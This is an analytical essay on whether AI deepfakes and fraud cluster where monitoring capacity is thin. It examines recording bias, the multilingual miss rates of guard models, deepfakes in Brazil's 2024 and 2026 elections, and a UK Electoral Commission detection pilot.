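# Do AI harms concentrate where human monitoring capacity is thinnest?

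## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In 2022 a political group attacked the mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana, with a television advertisement that used AI to put his face on an actor playing a scolded schoolboy. *‘Congress is pathetic’* (Swenson, Merica and Burke, 2024) reports that the mayor had too little money and staff to answer it. In October 2025 a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly, the favourite for the Irish presidency, withdrawing from the race. It drew almost 30,000 views in nearly 12 hours before Facebook removed it, according to *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (The Irish Times, 2025).

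Both were deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered audio, video or images that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. A common worry is that this kind of deception and fraud does the most damage where few people or tools check for it. Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute, a US think tank, expressed the usual form of this worry in early 2024. In WYSU's *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble*, an NPR story, he was less concerned about a fake of someone at the top of the ticket, which the national press would check, than about “your local mayor's race”. The same argument applies to communities whose languages have few speakers and to understaffed public offices.

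Put like that, the claim runs together three statements:

- Attempts succeed more often in thinly monitored settings. The success rate is the share of attempts that go undetected long enough to do harm.
- Attempts are more frequent there, target for target. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of possible targets, such as candidates, residents or applications.
- Most of the harm falls there. A setting's share of total harm is its part of all harm, in money or another stated unit.

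Deciding what counts as "long enough to do harm" takes some judgement. Thousands of people saw the Connolly video, but Connolly had been well ahead in the polls and won the election, as International IDEA records.

The three statements need not agree, because total harm in a setting is a product:

$$H = N \times i \times s \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible targets, $i$ the incident rate (counting failed attempts too), $s$ the success rate and $h$ the average harm from a success. The figures below are invented, and for each statement they include a case where only that statement is true. They assume that every success does the same amount of harm.

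| Case | Setting | Targets | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Incident rate | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Thinly monitored | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 1% | 29% |
| A | Well monitored | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10% | 71% |
| B | Thinly monitored | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| B | Well monitored | 10,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 2% | 75% |
| C | Thinly monitored | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1% | 91% |
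| C | Well monitored | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 5% | 9% |

Case A could be town politics in a country where people who make political fakes care only about the presidency. A local fake would usually work, but few people make one. In case B, there are many attempts per target in the small setting, but most fail, perhaps because voters there know the candidates personally. In case C, a language with a hundred million speakers and a handful of moderators can account for most of the harm because it has so many speakers, even though each one faces less risk than people elsewhere.

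In real data too, the total number of incidents can rise while the rate falls. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared US reports of self-driving vehicle incidents in 2024 and 2025. The count rose from 537 to 1,021, but the vehicles drove roughly three times as far, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

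### Monitoring capacity

Monitoring capacity means the people, tools, time and legal powers available to notice a deception, check it and act on it. A place, language or institution is thinly monitored if it has little of this capacity for the number of people or decisions it covers. Noticing, checking and acting draw on different resources, so each needs its own measure. One can measure noticing by counting the moderators who read a language per million users who write in it, and checking at a benefits office by counting staff per thousand applications. The simplest measure of acting is the hours between the first report of a fake and its removal.

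Counting the people who monitored Ireland's election would have overstated the country's capacity, because noticing the Connolly video did not get it removed quickly. Art O'Leary, the head of the Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee that “we caught it within minutes” and was content with the speed of the response, according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. The video still stayed up for almost 12 hours. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the account after a newspaper contacted the company. The chair of the media regulator told the same committee that the regulator's job was to find out whether platforms had acted properly, not to ask for removals, and that enforcement lay with the European Commission.

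The choice of denominator also matters. Swenson and colleagues reported that a local US campaign may have a handful of staff, a competitive congressional campaign dozens and a presidential one thousands. That gap is enormous per contest but can disappear when staff are counted per resident. Five staff in a town of 200,000 come to 2.5 per 100,000 people, while 3,000 staff in a country of 330 million come to 0.9. For a fake that goes out to everyone, staff per contest is the better guide, since one good rebuttal serves the whole audience. That reasoning doesn't apply to benefit claims, which somebody has to check one at a time.

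### Why the claim might hold, and why it might not

The sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued in 1979 that a predatory crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target with no capable guardian present. A guardian can be anyone whose presence would prevent the crime, such as a neighbour or a police officer. Crime can therefore rise without more would-be criminals. Cohen and Felson attributed part of the post-war growth in American burglary to more people spending the day away from home, which left their houses empty. If moderators, local reporters and caseworkers are the guardians against AI deception, that deception should be easier where they are absent.

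Gary Becker, an economist, had already put a related argument into mathematics in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay of 1968 that the National Bureau of Economic Research reissued in 1974. In Becker's model a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With a gain $Y$, a punishment equivalent to losing $f$, and a probability of conviction $p$, the expected utility is

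$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

Because $U(Y-f)$ is less than $U(Y)$, a lower chance of conviction $p$ raises the expected utility of offending, and some people who would have stayed honest start to offend. For example, a risk-neutral person might be able to make 1,000 dollars from fraud or 700 from honest work, and stand to lose 5,000 if convicted. Fraud has the higher expected return when $1{,}000 - 5{,}000p$ exceeds 700, so when the chance of conviction is below 6%. Becker cited early estimates from US state data on seven felonies, in which a higher chance of conviction was associated with fewer offences and usually had more effect than heavier punishment.

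This is an argument about how often people offend, so it supports the incident-rate version of the claim. It fits online fraud imperfectly. A swindler in another country may face almost no chance of conviction wherever the victim lives, in which case local monitoring matters mainly because it makes the attempt fail. A rough sum for such an offender would be

$$\text{expected return} = sV - pf - c$$

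with $s$ the success rate, $V$ the value of a success and $c$ the cost of making the attempt.

The best reason to doubt the claim is that where thin monitoring raises $s$, $V$ tends to be low, since nobody pays much to guard what is worth little. *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses* (Ehrlich, 1996) traces this idea to Adam Smith, who thought that accumulated property prompts both crime and the demand for protection from it. Suppose a fake in a council race works half the time and is worth 400 dollars to its maker, while a fake in a national race works one time in twenty and is worth 100,000 dollars. The expected gains are 200 dollars and 5,000 dollars, so a sensible faker would target the national race even though it is better guarded. Tighter checks there might cause displacement, the movement of offenders to another target, but in this example they would have to cut the success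 rate from 5% to below 0.2% before the council race became the better prospect.

AI changes the calculation mostly by lowering $c$. The council race is not worth attacking when a convincing fake costs 1,000 dollars to make, but it is at 10 dollars. With 20,000 council races and 50 national ones, a faker who attacked them all would gain 4 million dollars locally and 250,000 nationally, so even the share-of-harm version of the claim could hold if harm tracks the offender's gain. This assumes that cost was what held attackers back. If they had no interest in council races, cheaper fakes would change little.

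### Recording bias

Theory can't settle which of these effects is larger. The list of known incidents is a problematic test because it comes from monitoring, and people count incidents only where somebody is looking. The resulting distortion is called recording bias.

If two districts each have 100 actual incidents, and staff detect 80% of them in one district and 10% in the other, the records will show 80 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. The well-monitored district will appear to have eight times as many incidents, the reverse of what the claim predicts. The thinly monitored district would need 800 actual incidents for the two records to match.

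Recorded success rates can err in the other direction, making the thinly monitored district look worse than it is. Suppose half of all attempts succeed in both districts. The well-staffed district records 40 successes and 40 failures. In the other, a fake usually comes to light only after it has caused trouble, so its ten entries might be nine successes and one failure. The recorded success rates are then 50% and 90%, although the true rate is 50% in both. Mengesha and colleagues had a similar problem tracking intentional harms. Attackers don't disclose their attacks and failed attacks go unreported, so the team could not classify the trend in either AI-enabled cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

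They also describe the route into a public incident database as a series of six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it; then the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definitions. Because the losses compound, 26% of events reach the database if 80% pass each filter, and only 1.6% do if half pass each filter. Sudden, dramatic harm to well-resourced English speakers is the most likely to get through, while harm from a biased credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English is among the least likely.

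*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents from these databases, warns that such sources over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which also relies on them, covers 1,331 incidents involving children but gives no geographic breakdown because it did not code the country.

The dates of individual entries can show the same dependence on national news. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, dates its entry for the Connolly video, *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election*, to 22 October 2025, the day Meta removed the account. It dates its entry for the Shreveport advertisement, *Deepfake Campaign Ad Uses AI to Defame Shreveport Mayor*, to 17 June 2024, when the Associated Press story appeared. The advertisement ran in an earlier year, and a Louisiana station, Talk Radio 960, covered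 it then in *Louisiana Political Ad Uses Deepfake Technology and Goes Viral*. Two entries prove little, but a researcher using these dates to count local deepfakes by year would put the Shreveport advertisement in the wrong year.

*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2015), by the political scientist Nils Weidmann, measures recording bias directly. In data built from international news, insurgent violence in Afghanistan appeared more common in areas with mobile-phone coverage. Weidmann obtained military records of almost all insurgent attacks and checked which ones had reached the news. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to be reported, and the apparent effect of phones on violence disappeared in the military records. However, the abstract of the journal version, Weidmann (2016), attributes the effect only partly to reporting.

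### What would count as better evidence

Few people who study AI deception will ever have records like the military's, but they can use Weidmann's own diagnostic instead. Very severe events reach the news almost anywhere, so if a difference between places shrinks as incidents become more severe, uneven reporting probably explains some of the difference.

A more direct remedy is to apply the same search everywhere, with equivalent keywords and equal hours of work in each place. Planting identical test cases and counting how many get through is even better, because the researcher then knows about the cases that monitoring misses. The results also need a denominator, such as the number of candidates. If local races had 40 fakes among 8,000 candidates and national races had 10 among 20, the incident rates would be 0.5% and 50%, so the higher local count would not support the claim.

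Following the same places through a change in monitoring also helps, because each place serves as its own comparison. Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases cancel between two periods if the method of measurement stays fixed. But a change in monitoring usually changes the recording too, and a good study has to report whether it made harms more or less likely to be recorded.

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) comes close to this ideal, though it studies corporate misconduct rather than AI. It compares US facilities of listed companies before and after the local newspaper closed. Violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, and local economic conditions did not explain the rise. Losing a newspaper should, if anything, have reduced the number of violations that came to light, so recording bias would understate the rise. Press Gazette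 reported that the researchers could count only known violations and thought their figures were probably low. The effect was strongest in counties that had only one paper. The increase in violations is small, but the much larger increase in penalties suggests that the violations became more serious.

Planted test cases are easiest to use on software, such as a safety classifier, which labels text or media as harmful or harmless. A guard model is a safety classifier that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. A classifier's miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags as harmful.

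*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured both in eleven languages. The harmful items were hateful statements without slurs or explicit insults, and the harmless ones were messages that superficially resemble hate speech. The counts below are for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an openly licensed guard model, and are calculated from the paper's percentages and sample sizes.

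| | English | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages tested | 973 | 418 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 255 | 83 |
| False-positive rate | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Hateful messages tested | 140 | 140 |
| Hateful messages let through | 12 | 108 |
| Miss rate | 8.6% | 77.1% |

The guard model flags few Hindi messages, whether harmless or hateful, and misses more than three-quarters of the hateful ones. An auditor who looked only at false positives would therefore conclude that it treats Hindi speakers better than English speakers. A plain keyword list in the same study flagged no Hindi messages at all, so it had no false positives but missed every hateful message. The test messages are deliberately hard cases, and its developers built the guard model to judge requests to a chatbot, so these results can't be used to estimate error rates in ordinary traffic.

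Measured error rates would differ somewhat between languages even if a classifier worked equally well in all of them. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that with ten languages, 100 test cases in each and a true error rate of 10% in every one, chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst. The miss rates in the table differ by 68 points.

A classifier's miss rate doesn't measure how often fakes succeed, because a moderator, a reporter or a suspicious bank clerk may still catch a fake that the classifier misses. False positives also matter, because each harmless message that a person has to review takes time they could have spent on a fake.

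## Brazil's municipal elections of 2024

In October 2024 Brazil elected mayors and councillors in 5,568 municipalities, from small rural towns to the city of São Paulo. If thin monitoring attracts deepfakes, the thousands of small-town races should have been a good place to find them. Several groups of researchers were looking, because these were the country's first elections under a national ban on deepfakes. The most detailed count comes from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, and appeared that November in *Brazil's electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections*.

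### What the researchers searched for and found

From 1 May to 27 October, DFRLab looked for deepfakes about local candidates. The researchers had no reliable way to detect synthetic media across platforms, so they searched for people talking about it, using the Portuguese terms for "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence". They searched news sites and blogs; X, Facebook and Instagram; 290 public WhatsApp groups about politics; and the posts of 815 official profiles of mayoral candidates in state capitals.

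They found 78 confirmed or alleged cases in 67 cities. Of these, 65 targeted candidates for mayor, nine concerned council candidates and four concerned candidates for deputy mayor. Most were videos (48) or audio clips (17). WhatsApp was the main channel, with 25 cases, followed by Instagram with 13. In 27 cases the fake accused a candidate of a crime or other misconduct. Ten cases imitated journalists or news programmes, and five were pornographic fakes of women running for office. Of the 78 cases, 49 had been reported to the authorities.

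An earlier trial of the same methods shows how much they depend on complaints. In *The challenges of identifying deepfakes ahead of the 2024 Brazil election* (2024), DFRLab describes a search it ran from June to mid-August with NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. The two teams searched 1,588 WhatsApp groups and channels and 854 Telegram groups and found no electoral deepfakes. They also examined 58,271 posts by would-be mayors of state capitals. The word "deepfake" appeared once, on a joke video of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva that the politician who posted it had described as fake.

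Google Alerts, which picks up new web pages containing chosen words, did better, finding 16 cases. Newspapers or blogs had already reported all of them. Most had circulated on WhatsApp, where the keyword search had found nothing, and in most cases the victims had spotted the fakes themselves.

A deepfake was counted only if somebody recognised it, used the right term for it and got the complaint onto a public page. A fake that fooled everyone who saw it would be missing. NetLab UFRJ's *Lessons from the pre-campaign* (2024), the partner version of the same article, warns that the figures may be too low for this reason. This is a severe case of recording bias. A search that starts from posts rather than complaints, like the British pilot of May 2026, avoids part of that bias.

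The count also includes some cases that it shouldn't, because it covers allegations, and some of the items people called deepfakes turned out to be ordinary edited pictures.

### Incident rates

The 67 cities make up 1.2% of Brazil's municipalities. In those cities, candidates for mayor were at far greater risk than candidates for council. Roughly 15,000 people ran for mayor in 2024 and more than 400,000 ran for council seats, so the incident rates were about 0.4% and 0.002%, respectively. The exact totals hardly affect the comparison, because every municipality elects one mayor and at least nine councillors, yet mayoral candidates had seven times as many cases.

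This counts against the incident-rate version of the claim, since few people check what circulates about a council candidate. Recording bias must explain some of the gap, because a fake of a mayoral candidate is more newsworthy. But for it to explain the whole gap, the search would have to have been almost 200 times as likely to find a mayoral fake as a council fake, even though both kinds of candidate ran in the same towns and had the same local press. More likely, few people thought a council race was important enough to make fakes for.

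The comparison between big and small places is harder to interpret. The city of São Paulo had the most cases, with eight, or about 10% of the total, and has a little under 6% of Brazil's population. How exceptional that makes the city depends on what its case count is measured against.

| | São Paulo | Rest of Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8 | 70 |
| Municipalities | 1 | 5,567 |
| Cases per municipality | 8 | 0.013 |
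| Residents (approximate) | 12 million | 200 million |
| Cases per million residents | 0.7 | 0.35 |

São Paulo had eight of the 78 cases, more than 600 times as many per contest as the average municipality elsewhere. It had about twice as many per resident, but this is weak evidence of a difference. If cases were distributed randomly among residents, a city of this size would get eight or more about 7% of the time.

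State capitals are also overrepresented among the cities with reported cases. DFRLab describes cases in at least six of the 26 capitals that voted (São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro, Fortaleza, Salvador, João Pessoa and Palmas), or 23%. That leaves at most 61 cities among the other 5,542 municipalities, or 1.1%. If deepfakes were actually as common outside the capitals, almost 1,300 of those municipalities would have had one, and the search would have missed about 1,200. That is a lot to miss, but I wouldn't rule it out, because the same method found nothing in 2,442 messaging groups.

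The search also favoured capitals, because DFRLab followed candidates' own profiles only there. Judging by the trial, those profiles probably added few cases. Google Alerts probably skewed the count more, because it relies on press coverage and capitals have more journalists.

This evidence cannot show whether local candidates face more deepfakes than national ones, because DFRLab counted only content about local candidates in a year with only local elections.

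### Two small towns and a state capital

On 6 August 2024 a video accused the government of Igarapé do Meio, a town in the north-eastern state of Maranhão, of financial fraud in its schools. Its maker had altered a January broadcast of *Fantástico*, a national television programme, about crimes in three other Maranhão towns. DFRLab suggests that the aim may have been to damage the mayor, Almeida Sousa, who was supporting his wife's candidacy. According to NetLab UFRJ, she was running in a different municipality, Santa Inês. A count by city therefore lists the fake under Igarapé do Meio, although the votes it might have changed were in Santa Inês.

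In Monsenhor Gil, in the neighbouring state of Piauí, an Instagram profile posted a deepfake that appeared to show mayoral candidate Evandro Abreu giving voters misleading instructions on how to fill out their ballots. During the first round, the account was suspended for disinformation.

Someone noticed the fake video in each town, and in Monsenhor Gil someone also acted on it. DFRLab did not report how many people saw either video or how long it stayed up, so it is unclear whether either attempt succeeded. These two cases also can't represent the ones that never came to light.

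Small Brazilian towns also had more outside help than their size suggests. A national centre, set up in May 2024 by the Superior Electoral Court and six other public bodies, collected complaints from anywhere in the country and passed them to the platforms. Local electoral courts could also act. In Mirassol, in São Paulo state, a video used a fake voice of Lula to invite left-wing voters to the convention of a candidate from another party. The local court set a fine of 2,000 reais a day, about 368 dollars, for anyone who kept circulating it, DFRLab reported. The national centre's agreement with Meta, however, did not oblige the company to remove anything its own policies allowed.

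The checkers could not resolve one case, from Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará and one of Brazil's largest cities. During the mayoral runoff, an audio clip spread on WhatsApp in which a voice like that of the candidate André Fernandes talked about being worried about falling behind and about handing money to pastors and community leaders. Fernandes called it a deepfake, said he had complained to the Federal Police and accused his opponent of making it.

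Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024) reports that Comprova, a Brazilian fact-checking project, sent the clip to specialists. One expert pointed to irregular rhythm and intonation as signs that someone had generated, edited or imitated the voice. Another concluded that the voice was Fernandes's own. Websites that detect AI audio also gave conflicting results.

Fortaleza had journalists, experts and software to check the recording, but nobody could tell voters whether it was real. More staff might not have helped, because the weak point was the technology for checking audio. The doubt also helps guilty politicians, through what researchers call the liar's dividend. Once people know that deepfakes exist, a candidate can dismiss a genuine recording as one. In Palmas, another state capital, a candidate also claimed that a damaging audio clip was a deepfake, and that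 case was likewise unresolved when DFRLab published.

### How local judges applied the ban

The Superior Electoral Court's rules, adopted in February 2024, required campaigns to label AI-made content and name the tool they used. They also banned synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to harm or favour a candidacy, even with that person's consent. A candidate who broke the ban could lose the right to stand or, if elected, lose office. The rules covered campaigns, while ordinary civil and criminal law applied to everyone else.

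The text made no exception for jokes or for obvious fakes, but local judges made one. The national court had written the rules, and regional courts and first-instance judges had to apply them. The AI Observatory in the Elections, a joint project of Data Privacy Brasil and the research group Aláfia Lab, collected 60 decisions from 16 August to 7 October that contained the term "artificial intelligence". The outcomes varied with the quality of the manipulation and its potential to deceive, as Data Privacy Brasil found:

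- In Tauá, in Ceará, a judge considered a video with a flying saucer in it plainly playful.
- In São Paulo, a judge refused to remove a picture of a mayoral candidate in a jail cell, because it was crude and clearly unreal.
- In Cambará, in Paraná, a judge left similar material up as a crude manipulation close to satire.
- In Teresina, the capital of Piauí, a judge suspended an election broadcast because it did not disclose that AI had produced the music.

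A picture of an opponent behind bars stayed up, while a broadcast with an unlabelled song came down. This has some logic, since nobody would mistake the picture for a photograph and the broadcast broke a clear labelling rule. Other decisions are harder to reconcile. In Gravataí, in the far south, a council candidate posted a picture of two rivals as clowns. One judge accepted that it was a deepfake and ordered its removal. A second judge in the same case called it “not a deepfake, but rather a crude montage”, DFRLab reported.

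Bruno Reis, who was re-elected mayor of Salvador, posted two deepfakes of himself dancing to his campaign song. He labelled them as AI on Instagram but not on TikTok. The Observatory considered that they broke the ban, although they were harmless.

Judges in the small towns of Tauá and Cambará treated crude fakes much as the judge in São Paulo did, so these examples don't support blaming this unevenness on inexperienced small-town judges. The 60 decisions cover only cases that somebody brought, so they cannot show how often victims in small towns got no ruling at all.

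For the 2026 general election, the court added a blackout on publishing, reposting or paying to promote new synthetic content, Correio Braziliense (2026) reported. The blackout ran from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after, according to the free-expression group Artigo 19 (2026). Under this rule, busy judges do not have to decide whether a video would deceive anyone, but someone still has to establish that it is synthetic, which nobody could do in Fortaleza.

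The definition had also moved closer to what local judges were already doing. By 2026 content had to be somewhat realistic to count as a deepfake, according to Balduino's *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (2026). The national court also made exceptions. It did not punish a party that played a simulated speech by former president Jair Bolsonaro at its convention, because the audience was internal. In September 2026 the court returned to the scope of the ban in a judgment that could affect more than 50 cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

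### Whether the fakes did much harm

Data Privacy Brasil concluded that AI was used much less in the 2024 campaign than expected. The Observatory found isolated cases, most of which had little impact. Most false stories did not involve AI, and the most damaging one of the first round relied mainly on ordinary image manipulation. Candidates used AI more for campaign jingles, which were especially useful to council candidates with small budgets. A study by the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and think tank, similarly found that most of the AI content that gained traction was satirical and easy to identify, according to The Brazilian Report's *Once a trailblazer in electoral AI rules, Brazil is now falling behind* (2026).

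I take this as good evidence that deepfakes did not disrupt the elections as a whole, but much weaker evidence about any particular town. The Observatory found its cases on public platforms, in the press and through fact-checkers, and judged them largely by how far they spread. A fake seen by 1,000 voters reaches one in eight in a town with 8,000 voters, but about one in 9,000 in a city with nine million. In the town, it could decide a close race without attracting attention elsewhere. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2024, but a measure based on reach would tend to miss it.

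Average harm also differed by type of fake. The Observatory recorded at least five cases of sexual deepfakes of women candidates, all in cities in the wealthier south-east. Tabata Amaral, a member of Congress running for mayor of São Paulo, was a target at least twice. The press attention given to a candidate in the country's largest city did not protect her, although it probably made her cases easier to find than similar ones in small towns.

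### The general election of 2026

In October 2026 Brazilians voted for a president, state governors and federal and state legislators, and monitors recorded much more political AI content than in the 2024 municipal elections. The Observatory found 413 pieces on social networks between January and mid-August. Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, counted 920 AI items up to 28 September, of which 554 were deepfakes (Jornal de Brasília, *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa*, 2026; Bezerra, *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*, 2026). By the eve of the runoff Lupa had counted 1,423 posts, 54% of them without a label (The Rio Times, *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts*, 2026).

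| Election | Period | Deepfakes recorded | Deepfakes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal, 2024 | 1 May to 27 October | 78 (including alleged cases) | 0.4 |
| General, 2026 | 1 January to 15 August | about 335 (81% of 413 items) | 1.5 |
| General, 2026 | 16 August to 28 September | 554 | 12.6 |

The table does not show that national elections attract more deepfakes, because the three counts used different methods and AI fakes became far more common between the two elections. Lupa's fact-checks identified 39 AI fakes in 2024 and 159 in 2025, when Brazil held no regular elections, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). More checking does not explain the rise. AI fakes made up 4.6% of Lupa's checks in 2024 and 25% in 2025, which implies that its total number of checks fell from about 850 to 640. Two years of growth at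 that pace would multiply the 2024 rate by almost 17, to about seven deepfakes a day. One of the two 2026 figures is lower than that and the other is higher.

Lupa's figures also show that a national fact-checker may pick up little of the local material. Only about 13 of its 39 cases in 2024 had an ideological slant, and many of the others were scams using celebrities' faces. DFRLab collected 78 cases about local candidates in half of that year, though it included unconfirmed ones.

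Comparing candidates within 2026 avoids the problem of growth, since everyone had access to the same tools. The items were heavily concentrated on the top candidates. Lula was the target in 112 of the Observatory's 413 items, and his main rival, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, in 57, according to Bahia Notícias' *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA publicados*. If no item showed both men, they account for 41% of the total in an election with thousands of candidates. The next three on the list were Jair Bolsonaro, a Supreme Court justice and a well-known congressman. Caniato (2026) reported in *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno* that the two leading presidential candidates were also the main targets in Lupa's count.

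Per candidate, recorded deepfakes were far more common among the people whom the most reporters were watching. This fits the argument that attackers choose targets that offer a large gain, and it is the best Brazilian evidence against the incident-rate version of the claim. However, the Observatory classed 250 of the 413 items as satire and 163 as disinformation, and presidents attract more satire than state legislators do.

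The bigger weakness is where the Observatory found its material. Half of the items were on Instagram, 21% on TikTok and 16% on X, with smaller numbers on Facebook, YouTube and the video network Kwai. In 2024, fakes of local candidates spread mainly through WhatsApp, so the count would probably have missed a fake of a state assembly candidate that passed between family groups in one town.

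## Britain's local elections of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 much of England elected councillors, and some areas elected mayors, while Scotland and Wales elected their parliaments. More than 25,000 people stood, according to the Electoral Commission's *Post poll statement* (2026). The Commission, which oversees UK elections, tried out software for finding political deepfakes during the campaign. The software searched posts directly, whereas the researchers in Brazil had relied mostly on complaints.

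### How the pilot worked

The Electoral Commission ran the pilot from April to June in England, Scotland and Wales with the Accelerated Capability Environment, an innovation unit in the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. At the launch, the Commission said the system would look for deepfake audio and video meant to mislead voters about the electoral process or to depict candidates falsely, such as a video claiming that a candidate had withdrawn or an audio clip of a candidate making offensive remarks. The Commission did not mention still images, although an earlier outline of the plan, reported by The Guardian and summarised by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), had included them.

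The process had three stages:

1. AI tools assessed posts, gave them confidence scores and flagged possible deepfakes.
2. A human analyst reviewed every flagged item before the Commission took any decision.
3. If the item was serious enough, staff could warn the candidate or party, correct the claim in public, refer the item to the police or ask the platform to remove it.

Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, wanted candidates to hear about a fake within three hours of it appearing, “because that's the sort of time for it to go viral”. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that staff would not try to identify the maker first, since that usually takes weeks or months. The three-hour target applies only to warning the candidate, and the fake may stay up much longer.

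The Commission had no power to order removals. In January it was asking the government for that power, according to the Observatory's summary. In *Fighting the Fakes*, Eichler (2026) asked Rangarajan what would happen if a platform refused a request. He answered that the Commission's role was “not to police platforms” but to alert the right organisations, preserve the evidence and give the public accurate information.

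### What it found

Rangarajan gave the results in October, at a panel during the Conservative Party's conference. The software had analysed about 3 million posts and flagged 147 items. Ten were “really quite misleading”, and the Commission referred them to social media companies or the police. Ball reported that he said they had not had “a giant effect”. On the evening of the vote, he had said the Commission had seen no significant deepfakes affecting the elections.

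The software therefore flagged about one post in 20,000, and analysts referred 7% of the flagged items, or about three per million posts. Some of the other 137 flags may have correctly identified deepfakes that were satirical or harmless. Even if all 147 items had arrived in the five weeks before polling day, analysts would have had only about four a day to review, so they could probably have lowered the confidence score needed for a flag and checked many more.

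If each of the ten referrals concerned a different candidate, the incident rate was 0.04%, or one candidate in 2,500. The rate may have been lower, since some referrals may have been about voting procedures rather than candidates.

Rangarajan did not say how many of the ten deepfakes concerned council candidates. Suppose 2,000 of the 25,000 candidates were standing for the Scottish and Welsh parliaments. If fakes were equally likely to target every candidate, on average fewer than one of the ten would concern a parliamentary candidate, and three or more would do so only about 4% of the time. Three such cases would therefore be fair evidence that the makers of deepfakes preferred parliamentary candidates. Without the breakdown, the pilot shows that serious deepfakes were rare among the posts it flagged, but not whether they were rarer in council races than in parliamentary ones.

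### How much the pilot could have missed

Neither the launch statement nor Rangarajan's remarks in October named the platforms the system covered. Both described a search of online posts, so the system almost certainly did not cover private messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. This is a serious gap because WhatsApp was the main channel for fakes of local candidates in Brazil.

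It is also unclear how the Commission chose the 3 million posts. They average 120 per candidate, but people post far more about party leaders than about someone standing for a district council, so many council candidates may have had almost no posts in the sample.

Rangarajan gave no miss rate either. In April he had told Eichler that the Commission would judge the pilot by the action it took, which Eichler contrasted with judging it by metrics. Analysts reviewed only the flagged items, so the number of referrals, ten, does not show how many fakes the software missed. The table shows how many it would have missed at different miss rates, assuming that each fake concerned a different candidate and that the analysts made no mistakes.

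| Assumed miss rate | Seriously misleading fakes in the scanned posts | Share of 25,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.04% |
| 50% | 20 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 4% |

*Learning from the 2026 elections* (Lowther, 2026) reports that the Commission's September report on the English elections concluded that the pilot had found no evidence of widespread political deepfakes. That conclusion could hold for the scanned posts even if the software was quite poor. If it had missed 90% of fakes, 249 candidates out of 250 would still have had no serious fake of them in those posts. The conclusion is much weaker evidence about a fake in a town's WhatsApp groups.

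Checking a random sample of unflagged posts would be a poor way to measure the miss rate. If the software had missed 90 fakes, one in every 33,000 unflagged posts would have been fake, and an analyst who checked 10,000 of them would have a 74% chance of finding none. Running known deepfakes through the software would work better, especially if half showed party leaders and half showed obscure council candidates. Some detection methods compare a suspect clip with genuine recordings of the same person, and a first-time candidate may have few. If the Commission's tools worked that way, they would have missed more fakes of little-known candidates, whom the press was also least likely to defend.

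The Commission also surveys candidates after elections. Asking them whether anyone had made a deepfake of them would give an incident rate per candidate. It would also pick up some cases from private groups, because supporters often tell candidates what is circulating.

Ball reported that Rangarajan doubted the Commission was the right body to monitor social media on a large scale and thought others could do it better.

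### Why so many voters said they had seen deepfakes

A survey by the think tank Demos and the polling company Opinium seems to contradict the pilot. It found that 30% of respondents had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated video, audio or image of a candidate or politician online before the elections (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*). Demos concluded that deepfakes were “already flooding people’s social media feeds”. Opinium questioned 2,005 UK adults online between 30 April and 6 May and weighted the sample to represent the population (Opinium, *AI, elections and online misinformation*).

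The survey counted people who had seen political deepfakes, whereas the pilot counted individual items. The survey's 30% equates to more than 16 million of the UK's roughly 55 million adults, but a few popular videos could reach that many. Cooke (2026) reported that, among British politicians, respondents most often named the leaders of Labour and Reform UK as the subjects. About 16% of all respondents had seen political deepfakes more than five times, over half of those who had seen any. These results suggest heavy exposure to deepfakes of national figures but provide almost no evidence about council candidates.

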